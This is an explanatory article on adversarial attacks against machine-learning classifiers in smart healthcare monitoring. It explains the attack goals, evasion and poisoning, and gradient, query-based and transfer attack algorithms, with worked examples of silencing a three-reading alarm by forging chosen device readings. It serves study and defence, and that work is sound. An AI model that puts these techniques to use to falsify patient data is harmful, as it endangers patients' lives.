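# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning-based smart healthcare systems: untargeted, targeted and device-level attacks

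## Smart healthcare systems and the three attack goals

A smart healthcare system consists of medical devices that measure a patient, a relay such as a phone that passes on the measurements, and a classifier. The classifier is a program that turns the measurements into a reported condition ("high blood pressure", "asleep") or an action such as a dose of insulin. The devices range from bedside monitors and implants to consumer watches. Hospitals increasingly rely on remote monitoring to treat people at home, according to *Securing Telehealth Remote Patient Monitoring Ecosystem*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

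An adversarial attack on such a system deliberately changes the measurements, or the data from which the classifier learned, so that the classifier reports the wrong condition. Researchers first developed these attacks outside medicine, fooling spam filters by 2004 and image-recognition networks by 2013, according to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) applied them to a patient wearing several connected devices at once and distinguished three attack goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier reports any wrong condition, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it reports the one the attacker chose. A device-level attack achieves either result through as few devices as possible.

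### From the body to a decision

A smart healthcare system might include a pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. In the system Newaz and colleagues describe, the clip picks up an analog signal, converts it to numbers and sends them by short-range radio to a phone, laptop or watch. That device forwards them to a database on a local or cloud server. A central processing unit then prepares the data and runs the classifier. Depending on the result, the system may automatically deliver a new dose of medicine or change the medication, and it sends its analysis to the hospital or doctor.

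Devices send data at different rates. The glucose sensor in a worked example from *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (Deb, Lupu and colleagues, 2025) sends a value every five minutes, while an ECG produces data far more often. A preprocessing step has to sample each stream at its own rate and store the results in one array before the classifier can use them.

A different person could alter the reading at each of these stages. At the body, the attacker would be the patient or someone close enough to disturb the sensor. Deb and colleagues list electromagnetic interference from up to 1.5 metres away as a way to induce false readings in implanted heart devices. Inside the device, the attacker would be a supplier. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues in Modern Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Sikder and colleagues, 2021) describes malicious circuits added to chips during manufacture,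 a concern because outside factories make most chips.

An attacker who intercepts the radio link can read, change or block data passing between devices; *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) gives body-temperature readings as an example. Encryption would help, but many older medical devices lack the computing power for it. Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026) point out in *DSTAN-Med* that an attacker who takes over the relay can keep feeding in false values without touching the patient or the monitor. Engineers call this false data injection. Insiders can attack the server without having to break in. The 2021 survey by Newaz and colleagues lists manufacturers, physicians, hospital administrators and patients among the possible adversaries.

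At the last stage, an intruder who can rewrite the dose command or the message to the doctor does not need to fool a classifier, and NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Adversarial attacks matter most where the attacker can change the readings but cannot directly change the decision. They also matter more where no person checks the readings before the system acts on them, as in a closed-loop insulin pump, which measures glucose and adjusts the dose on its own. In home monitoring, the hospital, the platform company and the patient each run and protect their own part of the path, so nobody guards all of it.

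### What a classifier learns, and when an attacker can interfere

A classifier takes in features, which are numbers computed from the readings, such as the average heart rate over the past minute, and outputs a label from a fixed list of conditions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels on many correctly labelled examples as closely as possible. The developers then test the model on examples they kept out of training, and its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. After testing, the model classifies patients whose condition nobody has labelled.

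Four kinds of model recur in the medical experiments. A decision tree checks one feature at a time (for example, whether oxygen saturation is below 94%) until it reaches a leaf, which carries a label. A random forest trains many such trees on random portions of the data and combines their predictions. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sums into a probability for each label. A neural network passes the features through several layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear function between layers, so it can capture combinations of readings that a single weighted sum would miss. All four models divide the space of possible readings into regions and attach a label to each.

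The two main families of attack are evasion and poisoning. An evasion attack leaves the trained model unchanged and alters one patient's readings so that they cross the border between two of the model's classes. A poisoning attack interferes with training to move that border. In 2020 Newaz and colleagues distinguished three ways to poison a model: adding false records to the training set without access to the existing ones, changing existing records, and tampering with the learning algorithm. An attacker has to repeat evasion for each set of readings they want misread, whereas a single poisoning attack can affect every patient the model later assesses. The exception is a backdoor, a form of poisoning that makes the model err only on inputs that carry a trigger, so the attacker must control some of the training data and some of the later inputs.

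Many papers place evasion in the "testing phase", which here covers any use of the finished model, including on real patients. NIST uses the clearer term "deployment stage".

Faulty equipment also produces wrong readings, which can be hard to distinguish from an attack. In an example from Deb and colleagues, a fitness tracker shows an error message when its heart-rate sensor fails, whereas someone who intercepts its unencrypted signal can make the wearer's pulse look dangerously high or low. But many faults give no error message. Hasan and colleagues model forged data in four shapes: a sudden spike, a stuck value, a slow drift and a constant offset. Failing sensors produce all four, so the shape of an error is not enough to determine whether a person caused it.

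An attack differs from a fault such as a loose wire because the attacker chooses the error for its effect on the classifier. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, stress that adversarial inputs are not random noise and fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A random disturbance of the same size will seldom produce one, so a model that copes well with noisy sensors may still fail against an attacker.

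Recordings of real attacks would be useful for checking these claims. According to Hasan and colleagues, however, no public set of physiological monitoring data contains reliably labelled attacks, because such attacks are crimes and staging them on live clinical equipment would endanger patients. Researchers instead insert forged values into genuine recordings.

### Three goals, one patient

Newaz and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a patient who comes into hospital with breathing problems and low oxygen. Staff attach an ECG to measure the heart's electrical activity, a cuff for blood pressure, a pulse oximeter for oxygen and an EEG for the brain's electrical activity. All the devices work properly. The full set of readings is *x*, the true condition, "abnormal oxygen level", is *y*, and the classifier is *f*. Without interference, *f*(*x*) = *y*. The attacker replaces *x* with altered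 readings *x*′.

An untargeted attack succeeds whenever *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, whether the wrong label is "high blood pressure", "stroke" or "asleep". A doctor who trusted the label "high blood pressure" might give drugs to lower the patient's blood pressure while the lack of oxygen went untreated. The attacker can't control which mistake the model makes and so has little control over the harm, since some wrong labels would still bring a nurse to the patient quickly.

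A targeted attacker chooses a wrong condition *t* in advance and succeeds only if *f*(*x*′) = *t*. If *t* is "asleep", no alarm sounds, and a patient who needs breathing support immediately may have to wait for it. Other choices of *t* lead to harmful treatment. Hasan and colleagues give as examples a false blood-pressure reading that prompts staff to give unneeded vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and a forged glucose value that leads to a wrong and possibly fatal dose of insulin.

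They divide attacks into covert and disruptive ones, which don't correspond exactly to targeted and untargeted attacks. A covert attack suppresses a genuine alarm, so it is a targeted attack with a harmless condition as *t*. A disruptive attack raises false alarms until the staff stop believing the monitor. It falls between targeted and untargeted, because any disease label will raise a false alarm for a healthy patient, but changing "asleep" to "walking" will not.

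A device-level attacker looks for the smallest set of devices such that changing only their readings achieves *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y* or, in the stricter version, *f*(*x*′) = *t*. (The 2020 paper calls this a "targeted device attack", which is misleading because the attacker need not choose a particular wrong condition.) For the patient with low oxygen, the obvious candidate is the oximeter. Whether it suffices depends on what the classifier learned, since the model may not rely most on the device a doctor would. If the model is a tree that decides this case on oxygen saturation alone, forging the oximeter reading is enough. If it also uses heart rate and blood pressure, which tend to change when a patient is short of oxygen, it may still output "abnormal oxygen level" when the oximeter reading is normal but the ECG shows a fast heart rate. The attacker then needs to compromise a second device.

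### Two measures of success that do not compare

Experimenters report results in two main ways. Accuracy drop is the classifier's accuracy before the attack minus its accuracy under attack, in percentage points. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the attacker achieves their goal. The two measures are not interchangeable, even though both are expressed as percentages.

Even in the simplest case, an attack's success rate can differ from the drop in accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues attacked a 2018 image model that had only two labels for chest X-rays, collapsed lung or no finding, so any wrong label was also the one the attacker wanted. In one test, they computed the alterations on a separately trained copy of the model, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 15.1%, a drop of 79.8 percentage points. Yet 84.9% of the images ended with the wrong label. The 5.1-point difference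 is the share of images the model got wrong before the attack. A success rate that counts every wrong label therefore includes errors the attack didn't cause, which the accuracy drop leaves out.

With more labels, the targeted success rate and the drop in accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 sets of readings, 100 of them from patients with low oxygen, and the classifier gets all 100 right. An attacker alters those 100 to try to make the classifier label them "asleep". It labels twenty as "asleep" and fifty as some other wrong condition, and still gets thirty right. The targeted success rate is 20%, while accuracy drops by 70 points on the attacked patients and by 7 points on the whole test set. A reader who saw only one of these figures could greatly underestimate or overestimate the attack's effect.

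In their 2020 evidence for the scheme, Newaz and colleagues reported the drop in accuracy for untargeted attacks and the success rate for targeted ones, which they ran on only a portion of their data. On the same input and under the same limits, a targeted attack can never be easier than an untargeted one, because any attack that produces the chosen wrong label also meets the untargeted goal. But these results can't show how much harder targeted attacks are, because they use different measures on different sets of patients.

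Device-level results need to state both how many devices an attacker must compromise and how often compromising that many is enough. An attack that needs only one device means little if it works for one patient in twenty. None of these measures accounts for clinical severity. Misclassifying a walking patient as exercising lowers accuracy by the same amount as misclassifying a patient who cannot breathe as asleep.

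### Who would attack, and why

The most obvious motive for an attack is to harm a particular person, and at least one patient's doctors have taken precautions against this. Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, disclosed that when he received a new pacemaker in 2007, his cardiologist had its wireless function disabled for fear that terrorists might use it to send a fatal shock. Deb and colleagues include the episode in their history of medical-device security. It shows that people took the threat seriously, but it isn't evidence that an attack occurred.

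Fraud may be the more ordinary reason for an attack. Finlayson and colleagues point to a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. If insurers began to require a classifier's confirmation before paying, they argue, a doctor like that could alter borderline images until the classifier confirmed the diagnosis. An insurer could make mild cases of eye disease look healthy to avoid paying for surgery, and a company running a drug trial could make tumours appear to shrink. These scenarios were hypothetical in 2018, but the incentive for them already existed. Fraudsters also have an advantage over other attackers because they already submit the data as part of their job and don't need to break in. Fraud requires a targeted attack, since only certain diagnoses are profitable.

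Extortion and sabotage require less precision, because any disruption is enough. In 2016, a Los Angeles hospital paid 17,000 dollars to recover its systems from ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays. Its network had been down for ten days, according to the 2021 survey by Newaz and colleagues. The following year, ransomware directly affected around 50 British hospitals. In both cases, the attackers locked staff out of records and machines and did not need to falsify any readings.

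## How altered readings are computed, and what the attacker must know

An attacker must decide what false readings to give a smart healthcare system. The crudest choice is to replace all the patient's readings with those of a healthy person. This requires no knowledge of the classifier, but the attacker may need to control every device, and the sudden jump could stand out in the record. Researchers have developed algorithms that find smaller changes, or changes to fewer devices. These algorithms differ mainly in how much the attacker must know about the classifier.

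### What the attacker may know

Newaz and colleagues list four things an attacker may know about a monitoring system: the data distribution (the range of values each device produces), the system architecture (how many devices there are and how their readings correlate), the output labels, and the type of model, such as a decision tree. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a partly overlapping list for any classifier, written as a tuple (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*). *D* is the training data, *X* is the set of features, *f* is the learning algorithm together with the quantity it minimises, and *w* is the set of parameters learned in training, such as the weights in logistic regression.

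| What the attacker knows | Element of the tuple | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | Part of *D*: ranges, not the records themselves | Keeping forged values within normal limits; collecting similar data to train a surrogate model |
| System architecture | *X*, plus which device supplies which feature | Working out which readings to forge and which devices have to agree |
| Output labels | None | Choosing a target condition |
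| Model type | *f* | Picking a suitable algorithm; training a surrogate of the same kind |
| Parameters | *w* | Calculating the effect of any change without submitting it to the system |

The output labels are not a separate element because Demontis and colleagues write their theory for two classes, which leaves only one wrong label to choose. The list of four also omits the parameters, although Newaz and colleagues include them when they define a white-box attack. An attacker who had all of *D* and *f* could approximate *w* by retraining the model. The copy might differ slightly because training often involves chance, for instance in a neural network's starting weights.

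A white-box attacker has the whole tuple. "Black-box" can mean that the classifier returns a score for every label, such as a probability, that it returns only the label, or that the attacker can't submit any readings at all. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, call this last setting "no-box". Papers use "black-box" inconsistently. Demontis and colleagues, for example, use it to mean the case without queries, which they consider the most realistic.

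How often an attacker would have white-box access in medicine is debatable. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, think it unlikely because vendors of commercial software disclose little about their products, even to the hospitals that buy them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, nevertheless call the white-box assumption realistic because an attacker without the model can train a substitute and attack that instead. Their argument holds only as far as attacks on the substitute also work on the original, which varies widely. A white-box result is a worst case, the damage an attacker could do with complete knowledge. An insider at the manufacturer might have that knowledge, but a stranger who intercepts a radio link would not.

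Even the black-box attacker described by Demontis and colleagues knows which features the classifier uses. For an image classifier, this knowledge takes no effort to get, since the features are the pixels. A monitoring system, however, computes its features from raw signals, and someone who forges a heart rate of 70 for ten seconds may not realise that the classifier uses the average over a minute. Most of the algorithms therefore assume that the attacker has some knowledge of the architecture.

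### The three goals as optimisation problems

Suppose that a classifier gives each label *k* a score *F*(*x*, *k*) on the readings *x* and outputs the label with the highest score. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, express success through a margin *S*, the amount by which an acceptable wrong label beats its strongest rival. For altered readings *x*′, true condition *y* and chosen condition *t*, the margin is:

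- untargeted: *S*(*x*′) = [largest *F*(*x*′, *k*) over all *k* ≠ *y*] − *F*(*x*′, *y*)
- targeted: *S*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*′, *t*) − [largest *F*(*x*′, *k*) over all *k* ≠ *t*]

The attack succeeds when *S*(*x*′) > 0. (Strictly, they take *y* to be the classifier's original output, which is the true condition whenever the classifier was right to begin with.) The attacker's problem is then to

minimise ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ subject to *S*(*x*′) > 0,

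where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner describe three ways to measure it. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single feature, so it suits an attacker who has to keep every reading close to its true value. One can also just count the altered features and ignore how far each one moved.

Demontis and colleagues instead fix a perturbation budget ε and let the attacker make the classifier as wrong as possible within it. Minimising the change produces readings just across the border between two labels, whereas using the whole budget pushes them well past it. The larger change is easier to notice but more likely to work on a model that differs slightly from the one the attacker studied.

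Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker could solve the untargeted problem by solving the targeted one for every wrong label and keeping the smallest change. Some labels are harder to target than others. In their 2016 tests on a network that recognised handwritten digits, the average change was 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. In a hospital, the wrong label most useful to an attacker may well be one of the hard ones, because a decent classifier should keep "asleep" far from "abnormal oxygen level". With only two labels, as in Finlayson and colleagues' chest X-ray test, the targeted and untargeted problems are identical.

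A device-level attacker must also choose a set *M* of devices to control. A mask holds every other reading at its true value, so *x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for each feature *i* that comes from a device outside *M*. The attacker looks for the smallest *M* for which some *x*′ within the budget still gives *S*(*x*′) > 0. The framework of Demontis and colleagues can accommodate this mask because it already places a lower and an upper limit on every feature, and setting both limits to a feature's true value keeps that feature fixed.

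Eight devices form only 255 possible sets, so an attacker can run an ordinary attack on each device alone, then on each pair, and so on. Images have far too many pixels for that, so Carlini and Wagner start with all pixels allowed to change, run their attack, freeze the pixels that had little effect, and repeat. They warn that although no pixel can be removed from the final set, a different, smaller set might exist. Anyone who adapted this method to devices would have to freeze all of a device's features together, since one ECG can supply several.

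To be physiologically plausible, altered readings must meet further constraints. Some apply to a single feature, such as keeping oxygen saturation at or below 100%. Constraints that link features are harder to satisfy. Systolic blood pressure has to exceed diastolic pressure, and an ECG and a pulse oximeter on the same patient should report roughly the same heart rate. Such links can enlarge *M*, because an attacker who slows the heartbeat in the ECG data must also forge the oximeter's pulse or accept a mismatch that a nurse could notice. Demontis and colleagues allow for any set of permitted modifications, and their example is malicious software that must still work after the attacker disguises it. But the original versions of the Carlini-Wagner, ZOO and HopSkipJump attacks enforce only bounds on single features, so a study that applies them unchanged to vital signs may produce readings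 that no patient could have.

Poisoning is a similar but harder problem, which Demontis and colleagues write as one optimisation inside another. The attacker chooses training records that maximise the model's error on clean data, and for each choice the learning algorithm finds the parameters that minimise error on the poisoned training set. To improve a forged record, the attacker has to work out how the trained model would change in response.

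### A three-reading alarm

An alarm that uses only three readings is enough to show what each kind of knowledge is worth. Suppose it takes heart rate, oxygen saturation and glucose in standardised form, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It multiplies them by the weights 1, −2 and 0.5, adds up the products and then adds a bias of −1. The alarm sounds if the result is above 0. A patient with a fast heart rate (1), low oxygen (−1.5) and average glucose (0) has a score of

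1 × 1 + (−2) × (−1.5) + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 3,

so the alarm sounds. To silence it, the attacker has to bring the score down by 3.

If the attacker moves all three readings by the same amount *a*, each in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by (1 + 2 + 0.5)*a* = 3.5*a*, so changing each reading by 0.86 is enough. An attacker who controls only one device has to change its reading by more.

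| Readings altered | Change needed | Heart rate, oxygen, glucose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.86 each | 0.14, −0.64, −0.86 |
| Oxygen alone | 1.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Heart rate alone | 3 | −2, −1.5, 0 |
| Glucose alone | 6 | 1, −1.5, −6 |

An attacker who forges only the oxygen reading makes it exactly average, which should not arouse suspicion by itself. Forging only glucose would put it six standard deviations below average, which any sensible plausibility bound would exclude.

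The number of devices the attacker needs depends on the budget, which caps the change to each reading. With a cap of 2, the oximeter is enough, because its reading has to move by only 1.5. With a cap of 1.2, the oximeter can lower the score by at most 2.4, which is 0.6 too little. The attacker can make up the difference by lowering heart rate by 0.6 or glucose by the full 1.2. Heart rate and glucose together could lower the score by only 1.8, so every successful pair includes the oximeter. With a cap below 1, the attacker needs all three devices, and below 0.86 no attack exists. Because the minimum can be one, two or three devices for the same patient and classifier, a device count means little without the budget.

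An attacker who controls all three devices needs to know only the signs of the weights. Each of the three readings can be raised or lowered by 0.86, and only one of the eight combinations silences the alarm. Medical common sense might be enough to find it, since most people would guess that low oxygen makes an alarm more likely. To pick a single device, the attacker also needs to know the sizes of the weights. All three devices look equally good from the signs alone, but the glucose meter would need four times the change that the oximeter requires.

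Mistakes about the signs weaken the attack by different amounts. An attacker who believed that a fast heart rate made the alarm less likely would raise the heart rate reading instead of lowering it. The score would then fall by only 2*a* + 0.5*a* − *a* = 1.5*a*, and the necessary change would rise from 0.86 to 2. The same mistake about glucose would raise the necessary change only to 1.2. A mistake about oxygen would make the attack fail, because the score would rise by 0.5*a* however far the readings moved.

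Common sense is less reliable with a real classifier, because whether to raise or lower a reading can depend on the patient's original readings. For example, a very slow heart rate is as alarming as a very fast one. The attack algorithms compute the direction and size of each change for a particular patient, which the attacker would otherwise have to guess.

### Attacks that use the inside of the model

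For a model that isn't linear, the gradient contains those signs and sizes. It gives, for every feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone moves slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train neural networks, calculates the gradient quickly, but only for someone who has the parameters. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method on it:

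*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and ∇*J* is its gradient with respect to the readings. The attacker calculates the gradient at the patient's true readings and moves each reading by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which increases the error on the true label. In Carlini and Wagner's targeted version, the attacker uses the loss for the label *t* and subtracts the step, which moves the readings closer to being classified as *t*.

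On the three-reading alarm, the method moves every reading by 0.86. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the method is exact for two-label logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the same cap does more damage. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can go wrong. A later refinement takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each and clips the total change to the cap. Both versions move every reading, so the attacker must control every device unless they apply the step only to the features that the mask leaves free.

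Goodfellow and colleagues also suggest why tiny changes can fool image classifiers. If a linear model has *n* features with weights of average size *m*, a change of ε in each feature can shift the score by ε*mn*. The shift grows with the number of features, even though each feature still changes by only ε. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 1.6% to 99%. The three-reading alarm has weights of average size 1.17. If it had 300 features with weights of that size, a change of less than 0.01 in each feature would lower the score by 3.

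A monitoring system with a dozen or so features gives an attacker far fewer inputs to alter than an image does, so each reading has to change more. Demontis and colleagues likewise expect changes to be more evident when the classifier is simple and has few inputs. An attack's success on images is therefore a poor guide to how small a change to vital signs would be enough to mislead a classifier.

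Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that works. The condition that the classifier must output *t* is awkward for an optimisation algorithm, because the label stays the same for a while and then flips. They replace it with a penalty that shrinks gradually as the target label catches up:

minimise ‖δ‖² + *c* · max{ [largest *Z*(*x* + δ, *k*) over all *k* ≠ *t*] − *Z*(*x* + δ, *t*), −κ }

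The change is δ = *x*′ − *x*, and *Z*(·, *k*) is the network's raw score for label *k* before it converts the scores into probabilities. The constant *c* sets the weight given to success relative to the size of the change. If *c* is too small, the change is tiny and fails, and if it is too large, the search can settle on a bigger change than necessary. The evaluation of the method used 20 rounds of search for a suitable *c*, with 10,000 small gradient steps in each. Setting κ above 0 makes the search continue until the target label leads by κ.

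On the three-reading alarm with κ = 0, a value of *c* = 1 lowers the score from 3 to 0.375, and the alarm still sounds. At *c* = 1.14 the score reaches 0. By then heart rate has moved by 0.57, oxygen by 1.14 and glucose by 0.29, in proportion to their weights. This method concentrates the change in the readings that affect the score most, whereas the fast gradient method spreads it evenly, so an attacker could use the result to choose which device to compromise. The method also keeps each pixel within its permitted range by writing it as a function that can't leave that range. With different limits, the same technique would keep a vital sign within physiological bounds.

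Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to test defensive distillation, a way of retraining networks that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image. A low success rate can therefore be due to a weak attack rather than a robust model. This is a particular concern with the fast gradient method, which is less precise but faster.

Gradient methods don't work on decision trees because the gradient is zero within a leaf, where small changes to the readings don't affect the output. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) introduced an attack that uses the tree's structure instead. As Newaz and colleagues describe it, the attacker finds the leaf that holds the patient's readings and searches the neighbouring leaves for one with a different label.

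A decision tree might first check whether oxygen saturation is below 94%. If it is, the tree checks whether the heart rate is above 100, and outputs "abnormal oxygen level" if so and "asleep" if not. Otherwise, the tree checks whether systolic blood pressure is above 140, and outputs "high blood pressure" if so and "walking" if not. This tree classifies a patient with a saturation of 90%, a heart rate of 110 and a systolic blood pressure of 150 as "abnormal oxygen level". An attacker can change that output to "asleep" by forging only the ECG reading, or to "high blood pressure" by forging only the oximeter reading. To get "walking", the attacker must forge both the oximeter and the blood pressure cuff readings.

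For each leaf, the attacker counts the devices whose readings fail a condition on the path to it. The smallest count among leaves with a wrong label is the exact minimum number of devices an untargeted attack on that tree must compromise, provided the changes stay within the budget. For a targeted attack, the minimum is the smallest count among leaves labelled *t*. A search that stops at the neighbouring leaves can miss the best answer, because reaching a leaf on the far side of the tree may require changing only one reading. Newaz and colleagues used leaf search to count the devices an attacker must compromise. Counting is much harder in a random forest, because the altered readings must change the combined prediction of many trees with different thresholds.

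### Attacks that use only the model's answers

Without the parameters, an attacker can measure the gradient instead of calculating it. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, does this with two queries per feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues raise feature *i* by a tiny amount *h*, lower it by the same amount, and compare the resulting losses:

gradient for feature *i* ≈ (loss with *i* raised − loss with *i* lowered) / 2*h*

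The attack uses *h* = 0.0001 and a loss with the same form as the Carlini-Wagner penalty, but computed from the logarithms of the probabilities that the classifier returns. A well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one label, which would mask changes in the others if the loss used the probabilities directly.

Suppose the three-reading alarm is a logistic regression that also displays its probability, which is 95% for this patient. The attacker can then use six queries to recover all three weights exactly, apart from rounding, and can plan the attack as well as someone who had stolen the model.

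Attacks on images need far more queries. The Inception-v3 image network has 268,203 inputs, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore update a few randomly chosen pixels at a time, begin with a coarse version of the change and concentrate on the pixels that have mattered most so far. A monitoring system with fifteen features would need only 30 queries for a full gradient and none of these shortcuts. Having few features forces the attacker to make bigger changes, but it also reduces the number of queries needed to find them.

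Chen, Zhang and colleagues expect the method to work in principle on other kinds of classifier, though their experiments used neural networks. Trees and forests are difficult because their scores stay constant between thresholds, so changing an input by 0.0001 will almost always leave the score unchanged. The attacker would have to choose a much larger *h*, and the result would depend on that choice.

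Many monitors display a condition or an alarm with no probability attached. HopSkipJump works from labels alone. It needs a starting point that already has an acceptable wrong label. For a targeted attack this can be any set of readings that the classifier labels *t*. For an untargeted attack, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mix increasing amounts of random noise into the original input until the label changes. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

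1. A binary search along the line between the altered readings and the true ones finds the place where the label flips.
2. The attacker submits many small random variations of the readings at that place. Variations with the wrong label count as positive and the rest as negative, and their average gives a direction pointing away from the border, into the region of the wrong label.
3. The readings move in that direction. If they lose the wrong label, the algorithm halves the step until they keep it, and the search for the border starts again.

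On the three-reading alarm, an attacker could start from an average patient, whose readings are all 0 and whose score is −1. The alarm stops three quarters of the way along the line from the real patient to the average one, and seven queries locate that point to within 1% of the line's length. The Euclidean size of the change is then 1.35, compared with a minimum of 1.31. Further rounds, at a hundred or more queries each, would only shift a little of the change from heart rate to glucose. A strongly curved border would need more rounds, and the theory of Chen, Jordan and Wainwright guarantees only that the search converges, not that it finds the smallest change overall.

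Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found in 2019 tests on image networks that targeted attacks took more queries than untargeted ones, and that the difference grew with the number of labels. After 1,000 queries on one type of network with 10 labels, the median change to the image was 0.56 for untargeted attacks and 2.53 for targeted ones. With 100 labels, the medians were 0.20 and 6.12. After 20,000 queries they were closer, at 0.13 and 0.21 with 10 labels and 0.06 and 0.29 with 100. They attribute part of the difference to the targeted attack's starting point, an arbitrary image from the target class, because the search can get stuck there.

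How practical it is to make thousands of queries depends on where the attacker makes them. In 2019 Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes would need about three and a half days to deliver 1,000 values, and roughly half of the variations near the border would set off the alarm. An attacker who had bought the same product could run the queries in private if the copy used the same model. Newaz and colleagues class HopSkipJump as a white-box attack, which fits the attacker they assume, but the algorithm itself needs only the model's output labels.

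### Attacks without queries

An attacker who can't submit readings to the target can train a surrogate model, attack it with any white-box method and hope that the altered readings also fool the target. This only requires similar data, knowledge of the features, and labels. Newaz and colleagues assembled the data for their own system from public medical databases, and an attacker could collect similar data in much the same way. In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained the target on 5,900 images of handwritten 8s and 9s and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, without using any labels from the target. Other researchers query the target and use its outputs to label the surrogate's training data.

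Demontis and colleagues derive a formula for what the attacker loses by working on a surrogate. For a small change of Euclidean size ε, the target's loss rises by approximately

ε · *G* · cos θ,

where *G* is the size of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the attack is as strong as a white-box one. If they are at right angles, it achieves nothing.

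The three-reading alarm has weights of 1, −2 and 0.5. A surrogate with the wrong sign for heart rate would have weights of −1, −2 and 0.5, and the cosine between the two sets of weights would be 0.62. An attacker using this surrogate would need a Euclidean change of 2.12 instead of 1.31. This increase is smaller than the rise from 0.86 to 2 under equal changes, because the Euclidean attack changes oxygen the most, and the surrogate has the correct weight for oxygen.

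The size of the target's gradient, *G*, doesn't depend on the surrogate. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, models trained with a stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Simple models tend to make better surrogates. A complex model can change considerably when trained on a slightly different sample, so an attack built on it may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share.

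The surrogate need not be the same type of model as the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the inputs computed against a logistic regression, and a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap, misclassified 91.43%. These rates depend heavily on the size of the allowed change, since a large enough change will fool almost any model. Still, they suggest that hiding the type of model protects it less than one might expect. An attacker can also target trees and forests, which lack gradients, by computing the inputs against a surrogate that has them.

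Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a study of large image models which found that untargeted examples that fooled other models were easy to produce, but targeted ones rarely made other models give the chosen label. One likely reason is that an untargeted attack requires the two models to agree only on where the region for the true condition ends, while a targeted attack also requires them to agree on which condition lies beyond that border. The transfer attack on chest X-rays avoided this difficulty because there was only one wrong label.

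To choose a single device to attack, an attacker needs a surrogate that has the relative sizes of the weights right as well as their signs. Suppose a surrogate for the three-reading alarm has every sign right but has swapped the sizes of the weights for oxygen and glucose. Changing all three readings by 0.86 in the directions the surrogate indicates would still silence the real alarm. But an attacker who used the surrogate to choose one device would forge the glucose meter's reading, which must change by 6 to silence the alarm, instead of the oximeter's, which must change by only 1.5.

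## The 2020 simulation of an eight-device system

Newaz and colleagues tried five of these algorithms on a simulated monitoring system that combined the readings of eight devices, and presented the results at an IEEE communications conference in December 2020. Most earlier attacks on medical classifiers had altered images, stored records or the data of a single device. In the paper's introduction, they report that untargeted attacks lowered accuracy by 32.27 percentage points and that targeted attacks succeeded 20.43% of the time. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers assembled the data and on which attack they paired with which model.

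### The simulated patient

The eight devices are a blood-pressure cuff that also reports heart rate, a glucose sensor, a pulse oximeter, a chest monitor for breathing and sweating, an alcohol monitor, a haemoglobin meter, an EEG headset and a smartwatch. The researchers took ten vital signs from these devices and computed 15 features. The classifier chooses among 11 states. Five are diseases: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, excessive sweating, abnormal oxygen level and abnormal blood sugar. The other six, which the paper calls regular activities, are sleeping, walking, exercise, stress, heart attack and stroke. None of the devices measures cholesterol, so the classifier has to infer high cholesterol from other readings, such as blood pressure and glucose.

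The researchers collected 17,000 records, trained a decision tree, a random forest, a logistic regression and a neural network on 70% of them (11,900), and tested the models on the other 5,100. They ran everything in software, using attacks from an open-source Python library, so the results don't measure how hard it would be to break into any of the devices.

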